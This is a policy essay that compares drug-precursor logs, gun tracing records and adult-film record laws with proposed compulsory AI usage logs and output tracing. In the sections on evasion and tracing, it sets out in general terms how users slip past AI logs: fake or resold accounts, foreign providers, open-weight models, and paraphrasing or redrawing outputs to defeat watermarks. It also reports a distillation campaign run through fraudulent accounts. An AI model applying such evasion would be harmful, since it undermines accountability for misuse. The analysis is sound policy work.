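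Having fewer labs is still a benefit, even if methamphetamine remains available, because labs can explode, burn people and contaminate houses. Police reported more than 21,000 children affected by them between 2002 and 2011. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* concludes that the controls were probably worth the burden on lawful customers at first, but that the burden continued after producers adapted and the benefit shrank. Pharmacies still log their customers, although the supply chain the system was designed for has largely moved elsewhere.

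In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 37 controls on drug ingredients and classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. Five of the ten controls aimed at wholesalers worked, compared with seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales. These numbers are small and the controls differed in many ways, but the pattern is plausible, because a large producer may depend on a few wholesalers, while a cook can choose among thousands of shops and ask friends to buy ingredients.

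### Guns with the wrong name, or no name

Gun records have similar gaps. In a straw purchase, someone who can pass a background check buys a gun for someone who cannot, or who does not want to appear on Form 4473. The buyer gives a genuine name, address and identity card, but falsely states on the form that they are buying the gun for themselves. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this lie is a crime even if the real recipient could lawfully own a gun. In 2022 Congress made straw purchasing a separate offence, punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

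ATF reviewed more than 9,700 trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021 and found straw purchases in about two-fifths of them. Unlicensed dealing was about as common.

A private gun sale avoids the record. Federal law requires the dealer's book and Form 4473 only from licensed businesses, so in many states an owner can sell a pistol to a neighbour without any paperwork. In a national survey, Miller, Hepburn and Azrael (2017) found that 22 per cent of owners who had recently acquired a gun had done so without a background check. Alper and Glaze (2019) reported for the Bureau of Justice Statistics that, among prisoners who had a gun during their offence, about 43 per cent had obtained it on the street or from the underground market and only about 10 per cent from a retail source.

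A home-built gun may never have had a record. People can assemble one from a kit or unfinished parts, and if it has no serial number, investigators have nothing to look up. Police sent ATF 1,629 suspected home-built guns for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, which was still a small share of all the guns submitted.

In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treats some kits and unfinished frames as firearms, so their sellers must be licensed, put serial numbers on the products and keep the usual records. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch's opinion described a kit that a beginner turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Because the challengers attacked the rule as a whole, the Court needed only to find that the law covers some kits, and it left harder cases for later. Federal law still generally allows people to make a gun for their own use without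 a serial number.

The rule brings the companies that supply hobbyists back under record-keeping requirements, without requiring hobbyists to keep records themselves. This works for kits sold by identifiable businesses but not for parts that people print at home.

### Bankers on their own phones

In finance, the people who avoided being recorded worked for the firms that had to keep the records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US brokerages to keep business communications for at least three years. Firms archived office email, but bankers and traders increasingly discussed business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones. Some may have wanted to hide something, but many probably found messaging this way convenient or were answering clients who preferred it.

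In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. Staff, including supervisors who were supposed to prevent it, had discussed business on unrecorded channels since at least 2018, and the firm had often failed to search their phones when it answered subpoenas. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 more firms a total of $1.1 billion. By late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and collected over $2 billion in penalties, without having to prove that any missing message concealed a fraud.

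These fines gave firms a reason to monitor their own staff. Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that reported its own violations, paid no penalty. The approach depends on a licensed company with money to lose, and it cannot show how many conversations moved to phone calls.

The same approach could work for organisations that use AI. A recruiter who finds the approved screening tool slow could paste CVs into a personal chatbot account, and the employer's log would still look complete. A police officer could do the same with notes for a report. If the organisation were liable for the missing records, it would have a reason to provide a convenient approved tool and check whether staff used it. Nobody has similar authority over members of the public using AI at home.

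### Ways around an AI usage log

| | False entry | Entry in someone else's name | Leaving the recorded channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine log | Forged identity card | Smurfing | Shopping in another state; production without pseudoephedrine |
| Dealer's book and Form 4473 | Forged identity card; false entry by the dealer | Straw purchase | Private sale; home-built gun |
| AI usage log | Account with invented details | Borrowed, stolen or resold access | Foreign provider; open-weight model run privately |

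Opening most AI accounts is easier than buying a box of decongestant. A provider that asks only for an email address and a payment card has little evidence of who is typing, and one person can hold many accounts. Requiring an identity document would prevent some false entries, but it would considerably reduce users' privacy and wouldn't stop someone from borrowing a friend's account. If someone used a stolen business login, the log would wrongly list the victim as the user.

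Resellers make it even harder to trace usage to individuals. A reseller buys access from a provider and passes on its own customers' requests, so the provider's log may show one busy business account instead of hundreds of people. Many resellers are legitimate software companies, and a law could require them to keep their own logs. Such a law would have less effect on resellers that attract customers mainly by not asking questions.

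Anthropic described something close to smurfing in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual. Some of the access came through commercial resellers, one of which had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic noticed signs such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing, so event logs could help expose such a network if someone compares accounts. The pharmacy log records no payment details, so it offers fewer ways to connect a group of smurfs.

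A user can also choose a provider in another country. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell into its market, but enforcing it against a small website with no European staff or assets would be difficult. People in China also use foreign services, for example by using a VPN to reach ByteDance's overseas video generator. People could get around one state's prescription rule in a similar way by driving to Louisiana, but reaching a foreign website takes less effort.

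Using open-weight models is the most complete way to avoid usage logs, and a developer cannot withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. A law could require websites that distribute models to log downloads, much as ATF's rule applies to kit sellers. But a download record would show only that someone obtained a model, and anyone who had the model could copy it for others.

Switching to an open-weight model does not always avoid logging. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could keep a usage log. Someone who rents a bare server and installs the model would leave only a billing record. Organisations have fewer ways to avoid logging than individuals. Under the EU's AI Act, if an employer ranks job applicants with an open-weight model, the system is still high-risk and the same logging duty applies.

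### Which uses would move

People would probably leave a logged service if another model did the job well enough and they had time to plan. The table gives a rough estimate for several uses.

| Use | Likely response to compulsory logging |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Much of it would move, since image models that run on home computers are good enough |
| Scam messages and fake profiles | Could move easily, since fluent text does not need the strongest model |
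| Difficult hacking tasks | More likely to stay with the strongest models, through false or resold accounts |
| Impulsive threats or harassment | Mostly stay, because the user has not planned ahead |
| Hiring, lending and other regulated decisions | Stay, if the organisation is liable for missing logs |
| Lawful but sensitive questions | Some would move, or people would stop asking |

Some misuse has already moved off commercial services. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, warned in 2023 that offenders were downloading image models and running them offline, where no company could detect the activity. Mandatory logs on commercial services would not capture this use, though the requirement might still discourage people who lack the skill or equipment to run models offline.

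Supporters of logging can reply that most of the misuse found so far has been on ordinary accounts, and OpenAI's February 2026 threat report supports them. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the accounts of romance scammers, users with ties to Chinese police, and people running influence operations, one of which tried to discredit Japan's prime minister. Some of these people had the resources to run a private model but used ChatGPT anyway. Criminals often choose the convenient product, and a log would have recorded much of what these users did.

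The same month, Google's threat researchers also found that Xanthorox, a tool sold to criminals as an independent AI system, relied on commercial models, including Google's own Gemini. Customers who thought they had left the mainstream services were still using them, and the providers' logs would contain their requests, although under the seller's accounts.

But a provider can find misuse only on its own service. Its threat reports leave out a scammer who runs an open-weight model on a laptop, so they would show most misuse on ordinary accounts whether or not that was true overall. The reports do contain hints of misuse elsewhere. Reuters notes that the people behind several of the banned accounts used ChatGPT alongside other tools. In the Japanese case, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help plan the smear campaign and that the user later returned for help with a status report on it,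 so the campaign had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

The reports also describe how people behave without a compulsory log of everyday AI use. In 2004 most small labs got their medicine from ordinary shops, and a survey of seized labs would have suggested that a log at the counter would catch nearly all of them. Such a log did help for about three years. An AI user can open another account in minutes, so a usage log could work well for less time, although some users would still be careless.

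Police could help show how much misuse providers cannot see. When they seize devices in cases of AI-assisted fraud or image abuse, they could record whether the suspect used a personal account, a reseller or a private model, and publish the totals.

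## Tracing a product back to a person

Some people who misuse a product will still leave an entry in a log. An investigator who has a pistol or a fake photograph must then find the matching entry. US police can do this with guns because makers must put a serial number on each gun and dealers must record that number. AI output carries no such number unless the provider adds one.

### From the pistol to the first buyer

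Suppose police find a pistol. The Gun Control Act requires the maker to mark it with a serial number, the maker's name, the calibre and any model name. An imported gun must also show the importer's name and the country of origin. The officer should report all of these details, because two makers can use the same serial number.

The officer sends the details to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia, usually through a website called eTrace. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023), staff check the description against reference tables because officers initially misidentify about 30 per cent of guns. Staff can correct most of these mistakes.

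Software then compares the gun with reports that ATF holds. Dealers must tell ATF when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days, for example, so ATF may already have the buyer's name. ATF used these reports to complete about 7 per cent of trace requests in 2021.

If nothing matches, staff work down the chain of sales. The maker's records show which wholesaler received the pistol, and the wholesaler's records show which shop bought it. The shop finds the serial number in its dealer's book, and the matching Form 4473 gives the buyer's name and address. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), a successful trace involves an average of 3.5 licensed businesses, each of which has 24 hours to answer. If one of them has closed, staff search its old books in ATF's archive.

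The trace usually ends with the first retail buyer, because private resales need no record. If an owner later trades the pistol in at a shop, the dealer records it again, and that record could lead to a more recent buyer, but only if ATF learns that the gun came back. ATF used to require shops with many recently sold crime guns to report the used guns they acquired, without naming any buyers. It completed 17,396 traces using those reports in 2021. According to Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026), ATF suspended the programme indefinitely in May 2025.

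### What a successful trace delivers

The most recent figures come from ATF publications. ATF gives the number of requests, *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* covers success rates and buyers, and *Firearms Trace Data* gives the average time from sale to recovery. The turnaround time comes from the Federal Register notice.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Trace requests received | 654,879 | Fiscal 2025 |
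| Crime guns traced to a buyer | 79.8% | Guns recovered in 2023 |
| Average time to process a trace | 9.3 days | Reported November 2025 |
| Average time from sale to recovery | 7.14 years | 2024 |
| Median time from sale to recovery | 2.9 years | 2023 |
| Buyer known to be the person found with the gun | 12.8% | 2022–2023 |

ATF also publishes a higher success rate, 84 per cent for 2021, but it counts a trace as complete once staff confirm the maker or importer. The share of traces that reach a buyer is more useful to a detective. The average time from sale to recovery is much longer than the median because a few very old guns raise it. ATF treats recovery less than three years after sale as a possible sign of trafficking, and 49 per cent of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 were recovered within that time.

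Many traces fail for reasons unrelated to dealers' records. Between 2000 and 2021, ATF could not pursue 1.74 million trace requests. Half had an invalid or inadequate description of the gun, and about a quarter concerned guns made before the 1968 Act. Most of the rest were duplicates. Criminals also file off serial numbers, though ATF still traced the gun in 28 per cent of the 204,387 requests it received over the same period for guns with damaged or altered numbers.

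A successful trace seldom leads to the person who had the gun. Police had identified no possessor for 31 per cent of the guns traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023. Where they had, the possessor was the recorded buyer only about 19 per cent of the time. The buyer is therefore more often a witness than the person found with the gun, and may say that she sold it to a cousin or that a burglar took it. If several crime guns are traced to her within a year, she may be a straw purchaser.

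The number of traces doesn't measure solved crimes. Police in Wisconsin had 8,169 guns traced in 2024. They listed 93 under homicide, 192 under suicide and 383 as found firearms. The largest category was "Firearm Under Investigation". ATF warns that police do not trace every crime gun and that the traced guns are not a random sample.

### Why there is no register to search

A single national database could probably identify a buyer in seconds, but Congress has chosen not to allow one. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 restricted ATF's power to collect dealers' records, and since 2012 a permanent provision has barred the agency from spending money to centralise them. Spending laws have also restricted trace data to law enforcement since 2003. ATF even deletes the names in multiple-sale reports from its tracing database after two years unless a trace has linked them to an investigation.

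Dealers who are still in business therefore keep their own records, and ATF has to ask them about each gun. Some large makers and wholesalers let ATF query their electronic records directly. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), staff can search these records only by serial number, and the data stay with the company. ATF used this service more than 310,000 times in 2021.

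The records are partly centralised, because dealers that close must send theirs to ATF. That archive helped complete 46 per cent of all trace requests received in 2022 and 2023, but it has been hard to manage. When NPR (2013) visited, about 3,000 boxes were waiting to be scanned. The building's owner had warned that the floor would collapse if it held more than 10,000 boxes, so the centre rented shipping containers and staff searched the boxes in the car park. At the end of 2021 ATF still had a backlog of about 47 million pages.

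The ban on a register presumably slows police down, but it doesn't explain all of the delay. The average trace took 5.0 days in 2012 and 16.1 days in 2021 under essentially the same restrictions. Over that period, requests rose by 64 per cent and the number of staff fell slightly. ATF blames static staffing and outdated technology. By late 2025 the average was down to 9.3 days, still above the seven-day target for routine requests.

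The centre aims to answer urgent requests within 24 hours, and an official estimated to NPR that it did so about 90 per cent of the time in 2013. A farm-store trade group recently asked ATF to give dealers five business days to answer routine requests. ATF replied that Congress had set the 24-hour limit for dealers, and that the extra time could make the average trace up to five times longer because delays add up along the chain.

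Officials can look up a gun but not a person. Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026) reports that Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, regards ATF's long-term storage of closed dealers' records as a de facto national registry. That overstates what staff can do with the archive today, but software could probably read the names on many of the scanned pages. Customers of closed dealers therefore depend mainly on the law and on ATF obeying it. Customers of open shops are also protected because their records are kept in thousands of separate places.

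AI logs would lack much of that second protection. If one company handles billions of conversations, letting it keep the log still puts a vast collection in one place. Lawmakers could still copy the rule about serial numbers by allowing officials to ask who generated a particular image but not what a particular person has asked for. The provider would have to enforce this restriction in its software, since its log could be searched either way.

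### The dispute over old gun records

By the time ATF dropped the 20-year limit in 2022, scanning and electronic storage had made old records cheaper to keep. ATF had also counted 16,324 traces that failed between 2010 and 2021 because dealers had destroyed the records, including 1,013 in cases of homicide or attempted homicide.

That is about 1,360 failed traces a year. ATF estimated a much larger loss for the 2026 proposal. In fiscal 2024, a 20-year limit would have prevented the 49,920 traces that relied on older records, and a 30-year limit would have prevented 29,377.

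The new proposal would have a much larger effect because it covers ATF's archive as well as the records dealers hold. Under the old 20-year rule, ATF kept whatever closed dealers had sent. It now proposes to destroy most of those records once they reach the limit. Only 17 per cent of current licensees have held a licence for 20 years or more, so most of the useful old records are probably already in the archive.

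Everytown puts the loss higher still, at more than 67,000 traces a year. It takes an ATF finding that 12.9 per cent of traced crime guns had been sold more than 20 years before police recovered them, and applies that share to every trace request from 2017 to 2023. But ATF can calculate the time since sale only when a trace identifies a buyer, and many traces don't. Applying 12.9 per cent to the 2.3 million guns with a known time since sale gives about 42,000 a year, so ATF's estimate looks about right.

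The two sides also disagree about how much old records will matter in the future. ATF argues that they matter less each year, partly because the share of traced guns recovered within a year of sale rose from 19.3 per cent in 2017 to 32.3 per cent in 2021. Everytown points out that the share was back to 20.2 per cent in 2023, after a burst of gun buying in 2020 and 2021 had passed. It adds that makers and importers supplied 55.6 million guns to the US market in the 1990s and 150.6 million between 2012 and 2021. Records of those later sales will start to pass the 20-year mark in 2032. Everytown's argument is stronger, because the many guns sold in those years will eventually be old too.

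ATF's argument that older guns are less useful as leads is stronger. A pistol sold in 1998 may have had five owners since, and the first may be dead or remember nothing. Everytown replies that the first buyer can still give detectives a place to start.

ATF has not estimated how much money the proposal would save, and describes the benefit to the industry as "of unknown magnitude". Everytown suggests that dealers could instead send their oldest books to ATF for scanning, as ATF encouraged them to do in 2013. Dealers would no longer have to store those books and ATF could still use them for traces, but this would enlarge the archive that gun-rights groups most distrust. The comment period on the proposal closed in August 2026.

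### What one more year is worth

The gun figures suggest a way to choose a retention period for any compulsory record. Keeping records for one more year helps only the traces that need a record from that extra year. If officials complete *n* traces a year, and a share *s* of them rely on records between 20 and 21 years old, extending the limit from 20 to 21 years saves *n × s* traces a year.

For guns, *n* was roughly 450,000 in fiscal 2024. Moving from a 20-year limit to a 30-year one would have saved 20,543 traces (49,920 − 29,377), or about 2,050 for each extra year, so *s* is about 0.45 per cent. About a fifth of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023, more than 80,000, had been sold less than a year earlier. The first year of retention therefore saves about 40 times as many traces as a year between 20 and 30.

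The later years of records may still be useful. A legislator has to compare 2,050 traces with the cost of keeping another year of records and the risk to the people named in them. A trace in a murder case also deserves more weight than one for a pistol found in a hedge.

If dealers destroy records after 20 years, few traces will succeed with older records, and an analyst who looks only at successful traces could wrongly conclude that nobody needs them. ATF avoided this problem between 2010 and 2021 because it also counted failed traces. AI providers that delete conversations after 30 days would face the same problem, since every successful official request would concern a recent conversation, whatever officials had asked for.

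Suppose officials ask a provider about 1,000 outputs a year, of which 600 are less than 30 days old, 300 are between 30 and 180 days old, and 100 are older. These numbers are invented to show the calculation. Keeping conversations for 30 days would let the provider answer 600 requests a year, an average of 20 for each day of retention. Extending retention to 180 days would let it answer 300 more, an average of two for each added day, but it would hold six times as many conversations at any moment.

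The time before a harmful output is noticed would surely differ by type of harm. A faked video of a candidate probably attracts attention within days, but a person may not discover an intimate fake of herself for years. A single retention period would therefore be too long for some outputs and too short for others. Legislators could start with a modest period and require providers to publish the age of the output in every official request, including requests they could not answer. They could then use those ages to adjust the period.

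### Three ways to look up AI output

Even a log kept for years is useless for tracing if nobody can find the right entry. Suppose someone generates a picture of a mayor accepting an envelope of cash, crops it, and posts it anonymously. Police take the picture to the company whose model they suspect was used. The company could search its log in three ways.

**A hash** is the simplest method. A match is practically certain to be right, but the lookup works only with an exact copy. The search finds nothing here because cropping changed the file. It would also fail if the social network had compressed the picture, even invisibly. Adding a single comma to a text would have the same effect.

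A company can make hashes more likely to match edited text by hashing small pieces of it. A 400-word letter contains 393 overlapping strings of eight words. Changing one word in the middle alters eight of them and leaves 385 to match, but changing every eighth word, 50 in all, leaves none. Storing a 32-byte hash for each string would take about 12.6 kilobytes, roughly five times as much as the letter, so the company might as well keep the text if the law allows it.

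**A similarity search** looks for outputs that are close to the police's file. Software turns each output into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures or passages get similar lists, and reports every entry whose list is within a chosen distance of the file's. The cropped picture of the mayor and a letter with a few changed words would probably still be close to their originals. But if the user asks another AI system to rewrite the letter or redraw the picture, the result may be further from the original than some unrelated outputs.

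A second problem is that searching a large log can produce many false matches, even when errors are rare. At 3 billion exchanges a day, the assumption used earlier to estimate storage, a chatbot produces a trillion log entries in about 11 months. If the search wrongly reports a match once in every billion comparisons, comparing one letter with all of those entries would yield about 1,000 false matches. The true entry might also be among the results, but if the letter came from another company's model, every match would be false.

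| Entries searched | Time to produce them | False matches at one error per billion | False matches at one error per trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | One day | 3 | 0.003 |
| 21 billion | One week | 21 | 0.021 |
| 90 billion | 30 days | 90 | 0.09 |
| 1 trillion | About 11 months | 1,000 | 1 |

Knowing roughly when someone generated the output helps a great deal. The date it was first posted gives only the latest possible day, though, and a user could wait months before posting. The company can also require a closer match, but a stricter search misses more edited copies. Ranking the matches by closeness would often put the true entry near the top, though it might not if the copy was heavily edited.

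The table also assumes that errors fall at random, but they won't. Thousands of people ask for a polite resignation letter, and many of the answers will be nearly identical. An error rate measured on varied text would be far too low for short, ordinary messages, which many scammers send. Each false match could also expose a stranger's conversation to the police. A law that allows similarity searches should at least limit how many matches an official may open.

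**An embedded identifier** comes closest to a serial number. The provider puts the same code in the output and the log. The code can go in the file's metadata, like the reference number in China's hidden labels, but a screenshot can remove it. It can also go in the content itself, as a watermark. For images, software changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. For text, it nudges the model's choice of words into a pattern that someone with the right key can detect.

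With the identifier, the company reads one code and looks up one log entry instead of making a trillion comparisons. The log doesn't need a copy of the output, so an event log with one extra field would be enough. However, a watermark that shows only that the company's model made the output cannot identify a user. The code needs at least 40 bits to give each of a trillion outputs its own number (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion), and in practice more.

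The extra length guards against misreadings. If the code had only 40 bits, almost every code would belong to some entry, and a damaged watermark would probably point to an innocent user. With 64 bits, a random misreading would match a real entry about once in 18 million times. But a longer code needs more content to hold it, which is easy to find in a large image and hard to find in a two-line text message.

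A good image watermark may survive compression and a modest crop, but redrawing the picture with another model can remove it. Paraphrasing or translating a text can destroy the word pattern that serves as its watermark. ATF has a 28 per cent success rate in recovering filed-off serial numbers from the metal, but a rewritten paragraph may retain no trace of the original wording. Someone could also copy a user's watermark onto a picture that user never made.

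| What happened to the output | Hash | Similarity search | Embedded identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finds the entry | Finds it, perhaps among false matches | Finds the entry |
| A website compressed the image | Fails | Usually finds it | Watermark usually survives; metadata may not |
| Someone cropped the image or changed a few words | Fails, unless the company hashed pieces | Usually finds it | Usually survives if enough content remains |
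| Another model rewrote or redrew it | Fails | May miss it | Often fails |
| Someone added another user's identifier | No match | No true match | Points to the wrong user |
| It came from a model with no log | No match | False matches only | Usually no identifier |

Combining methods may work best for images. The company would read the identifier, find the one entry it points to, and compare the police's file with a compact fingerprint of the image stored there. A forged or misread identifier would usually fail that comparison. Because the company would compare the file with one entry instead of a trillion, an error rate of one in a billion would be more than low enough. Text is harder to trace, especially when it is short, and a careful user can defeat all three methods by rewriting it by hand.

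Even a correct match would identify only the account that generated the output. Unlike a pistol, a picture can be copied by thousands of people within an hour. The person who posted the picture of the mayor may never have used the AI service, and the person who generated it may have meant it as a private joke. Like the first buyer of a gun, the account holder could be the culprit, a witness or the victim of a stolen login.

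## Using the records in court

An investigator who has found the right account still has to turn the log entry into evidence. Prosecutors can use a compulsory record to prove the crime the law was meant to prevent, such as filming a child for pornography or arming a trafficker. They can also charge someone with falsifying the record or failing to keep it, and an honest record-keeper can produce it as a defence. The best-known cases under Section 2257, and many of those based on gun forms, are about the record itself.

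### The Girls Gone Wild case

Federal prosecutors apparently brought no charges under Section 2257 until 2006, about 16 years after Congress made record-keeping failures a crime. According to the Department of Justice's *‘Girls Gone Wild’ Pleads Guilty In Sexual Exploitation Case* (2006), Mantra Films, the company behind the Girls Gone Wild videos, pleaded guilty to three counts of failing to keep records and seven of failing to label its films. Prosecutors agreed to drop ten labelling charges against a related company, MRA Holding, after three years if it obeyed the law and gave a government-chosen monitor full access to its books and production sites. The founder, Joseph Francis, pleaded guilty to two counts in Los Angeles. The companies agreed to pay $1.6 million and Francis $500,000, for the usually quoted total of $2.1 million.

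The companies admitted that in 2002 they had at least twice filmed minors in explicit scenes and sold the footage on DVD, according to the Department of Justice's *‘Girls Gone Wild’ Company Sentenced to Pay $1.6 Million in Fines* (2006). The Associated Press (2006) reported that the case stemmed from the filming of two 17-year-olds, and that the judge made Francis read one woman's account of the harm aloud in court. Yet the convictions were for record-keeping and labeling violations. Prosecutors did not need to establish any performer's age or call her as a witness to prove that a file was missing. The plea agreement doesn't show whether they could have proved a more serious charge.

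The FBI's inspections were less productive. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Holder*, District Judge Baylson (2013) recounted that agents found some violation at 86 per cent of the producers they visited between July 2006 and September 2007. Only one producer had no records. Many of the other faults were technical, such as a label that appeared on screen too briefly, and the team usually gave producers about a week to fix them. Agents suspected that one document was false because it gave the performer's birthday in the Buddhist calendar, but Thailand uses that calendar officially, so the document may have been genuine.

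A producer who knowingly films a 17-year-old is unlikely to file a copy of her real identity card, so the records will seldom prove that crime. When the case returned to court, the government argued instead that convictions are hard to get when the child in an image is an older teenager, and that the record-keeping duty deters producers from filming older teenagers, according to Baylson's summary in *Free Speech Coal., Inc. v. Sessions*. An FBI agent added that the bureau was less likely to investigate images of people whose age was unclear. Supporters of the law writing in The Conversation acknowledged that there had been few prosecutions but thought the penalties were still an important deterrent.

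Judge Baylson was not persuaded that criminal penalties for poor record-keeping were necessary. In 2018 he ruled that the government could punish the producers who had sued if they failed to check performers' ages, but not if they failed to keep records or label their material. Other producers must still keep the records, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Long-Running 2257 Legal Battle Over as FSC Declares Victory*.

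The files may be more useful to honest producers, who can show that they checked a performer's age by producing a copy of a convincing forged ID card. Section 2257 restricts the use of its records against people, so it does not stop a producer from relying on them. But the industry had a reason to keep such evidence even without the law. Jeffrey Douglas, a lawyer who chaired the Free Speech Coalition, testified that before the law, producers universally used signed releases that included some statement of the performer's age.

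### Lies on Form 4473

Prosecutors more often have a usable record in gun cases, because the buyer signs a form. Lying on that form is a crime even if the gun never hurts anyone. The form shows what the buyer stated, but prosecutors usually need other evidence to prove the statement was false.

In the *Abramski* case, a former police officer bought a Glock pistol for his uncle and stated on the form that he was the actual buyer. The dealer's paperwork looked in order, but the uncle had sent him a $400 cheque with the gun's name on the memo line, and agents searching the buyer's home over an unrelated crime found the uncle's receipt.

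Hunter Biden's case had a similar structure. In June 2024 a federal jury in Delaware convicted him of three felonies over a revolver he had bought in 2018. Two were for falsely telling the dealer that he was not using illegal drugs, and the third was for having the gun while he was using them. Prosecutors relied on his memoir, text messages and witnesses to show he was using drugs at the time. President Biden, his father, pardoned him that December, before sentencing.

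These cases are rare compared with the number of false answers. In fiscal 2017 federal background checks led to about 112,000 refused sales, and many of those buyers had presumably answered falsely. A 2018 Government Accountability Office study found that ATF had investigated about 12,700 of the refusals and that federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases. Prosecutors may reasonably have had more urgent work, since some buyers will have misunderstood the question and refused buyers left without a gun. Still, a signed false form by itself seldom led to prosecution.

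A pharmacy log can come closer to proving the underlying crime, because one customer's entries can add up to an illegal quantity. Prosecutors again need other evidence, such as a witness or the cook's messages, against a smurf, who buys legal amounts for a cook.

### When a required record would be a confession

Under the required-records doctrine, US courts have allowed most laws that make people record their own offences and show the record to officials. Such laws might seem to violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case.

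The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). During the Second World War, a fruit and vegetable wholesaler had to keep his usual sales records so that officials could check his prices. Officials suspected him of tie-in sales, in which a customer has to buy one product to get another, and demanded his invoices. He handed them over while claiming his constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. He later argued that investigators had used a customer's name in those invoices to find evidence against him.

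The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the records had a public character that private papers lack, because a valid regulation required them, they were relevant to its purpose, and he needed a licence to trade. Congress had put similar provisions in laws on shipping, stock exchanges, wages and much else, so a ruling for the wholesaler would have made many of those laws harder to enforce.

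Twenty years later the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in *Marchetti v. United States*. Federal law required professional gamblers to register with the tax authorities, give their addresses, name their employees and pay $50 a year. Every state except Nevada broadly banned gambling, and tax offices gave prosecutors lists of registered gamblers, so registering was close to confessing to a crime.

Justice Harlan's opinion distinguished the gambler's position from the wholesaler's on three grounds. The gambler had to supply new information instead of preserving records he normally kept. The information did not become public merely because the government wanted it. And the duty fell on a "selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities", whereas price control covered ordinary trade. The gambling tax remained valid, but someone who properly claimed the privilege had a complete defence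 to a charge of failing to register or pay the tax.

On the same day in January 1968, the Court applied this reasoning to guns in *Haynes v. United States*. The National Firearms Act covers weapons such as machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns. Its registration duty fell mainly on people who had obtained such a weapon without following the Act's other rules, so registering would have exposed them to prosecution. As FindLaw explains, the decision effectively exempted convicted felons from registration. Congress could therefore no longer punish some of the people it most wanted to register for failing to do so.

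An AI company would have little chance of using this defence against a logging law. Under US law, corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, and providers of general AI services are not a group inherently suspected of crime. Users would struggle too, because the law would compel the company, not the user, to make the record. A rule requiring individuals to register before using software built to create sexual images of people without their consent would be much closer to *Marchetti*.

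### Limits on how prosecutors use the records

In *Marchetti*, the government proposed a compromise in which gamblers would still have to register but prosecutors could not use the information against them. The Court found the idea attractive but left the choice to Congress, which had clearly wanted prosecutors to have the lists. Under the compromise, state prosecutors would also have had to show in each gambling case that their evidence came from somewhere else.

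Congress adopted a version of the idea for guns within nine months, in 26 U.S.C. 5848, "Restrictive use of information." Section 2257(d) of the federal criminal code contains another for adult-film records. The table compares the two provisions.

| | National Firearms Act, 26 U.S.C. 5848 | Section 2257(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The individual who had to submit or keep the record, but not a company | Any person |
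| What prosecutors may not prove with it | Crimes committed before or at the time of the filing | Any violation of law, apart from the exceptions |
| Exceptions | Giving false information | Child exploitation, obscenity and giving false information |

Suppose a man applies in March to register a short-barrelled shotgun. Prosecutors cannot use the application to prove that he illegally had another such gun in February, but they can use it if he robs a shop with the shotgun in June or if he gave a false name. The Supreme Court upheld the revised firearms law in 1971, in *United States v. Freed*, and declined to extend the privilege against self-incrimination to crimes that a person had yet to commit.

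Both provisions also bar indirect use. If Justice Department investigators learned from a producer's files that he had made 40 films in a year when he reported income from ten, tax prosecutors could not build a case on that discovery. Gun buyers have no comparable protection for what they write on an ordinary Form 4473.

Congress can widen the exceptions later. Until 2003, prosecutors could use a performer's file only to prove a violation of Section 2257 itself or the giving of false information. A file showing that a performer was 16 was therefore not admissible to prove that the producer had sexually exploited her. Congress closed that gap by adding the other child-exploitation offences. It also added obscenity, even though material can be obscene when every performer is an adult.

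The Constitution probably would not require a use restriction for AI usage logs, so lawmakers would have to choose to add one. A law meant to help trace fake intimate images could bar officials from using the same log in tax or immigration cases. The ban would need to cover indirect use, because a conversation about undeclared income is most useful as a lead. It should also protect the users, whose words the log contains. A restriction modelled on the firearms provision would protect only the individual who kept the record.

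### Getting a machine log into evidence

A prosecutor who is allowed to use a log must still persuade a judge to admit it. One obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person expresses, so several appeals courts have held that data a machine generates without human input is not hearsay. Those rulings probably cover the time, account number and model version in an event log.

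The contents of a conversation raise different issues. A prompt is a person's words, but prosecutors can offer a defendant's own words against him if they can show that he wrote them. They usually offer the model's output to show that the model produced it, not that it is true. For example, if a defendant is charged with using a chatbot to write a fake bank letter about a frozen account, the prosecutor offers the letter to show that the chatbot wrote it, not that the account is frozen.

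People also write some of the entries, such as an employee's note explaining why a company approved a new model. The usual way to admit these is under the business records exception to the hearsay rule. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the entry, or supplied the information for it, at about the time the event happened, and the company must have made such records as a regular practice. A judge can still exclude an entry if the other side shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

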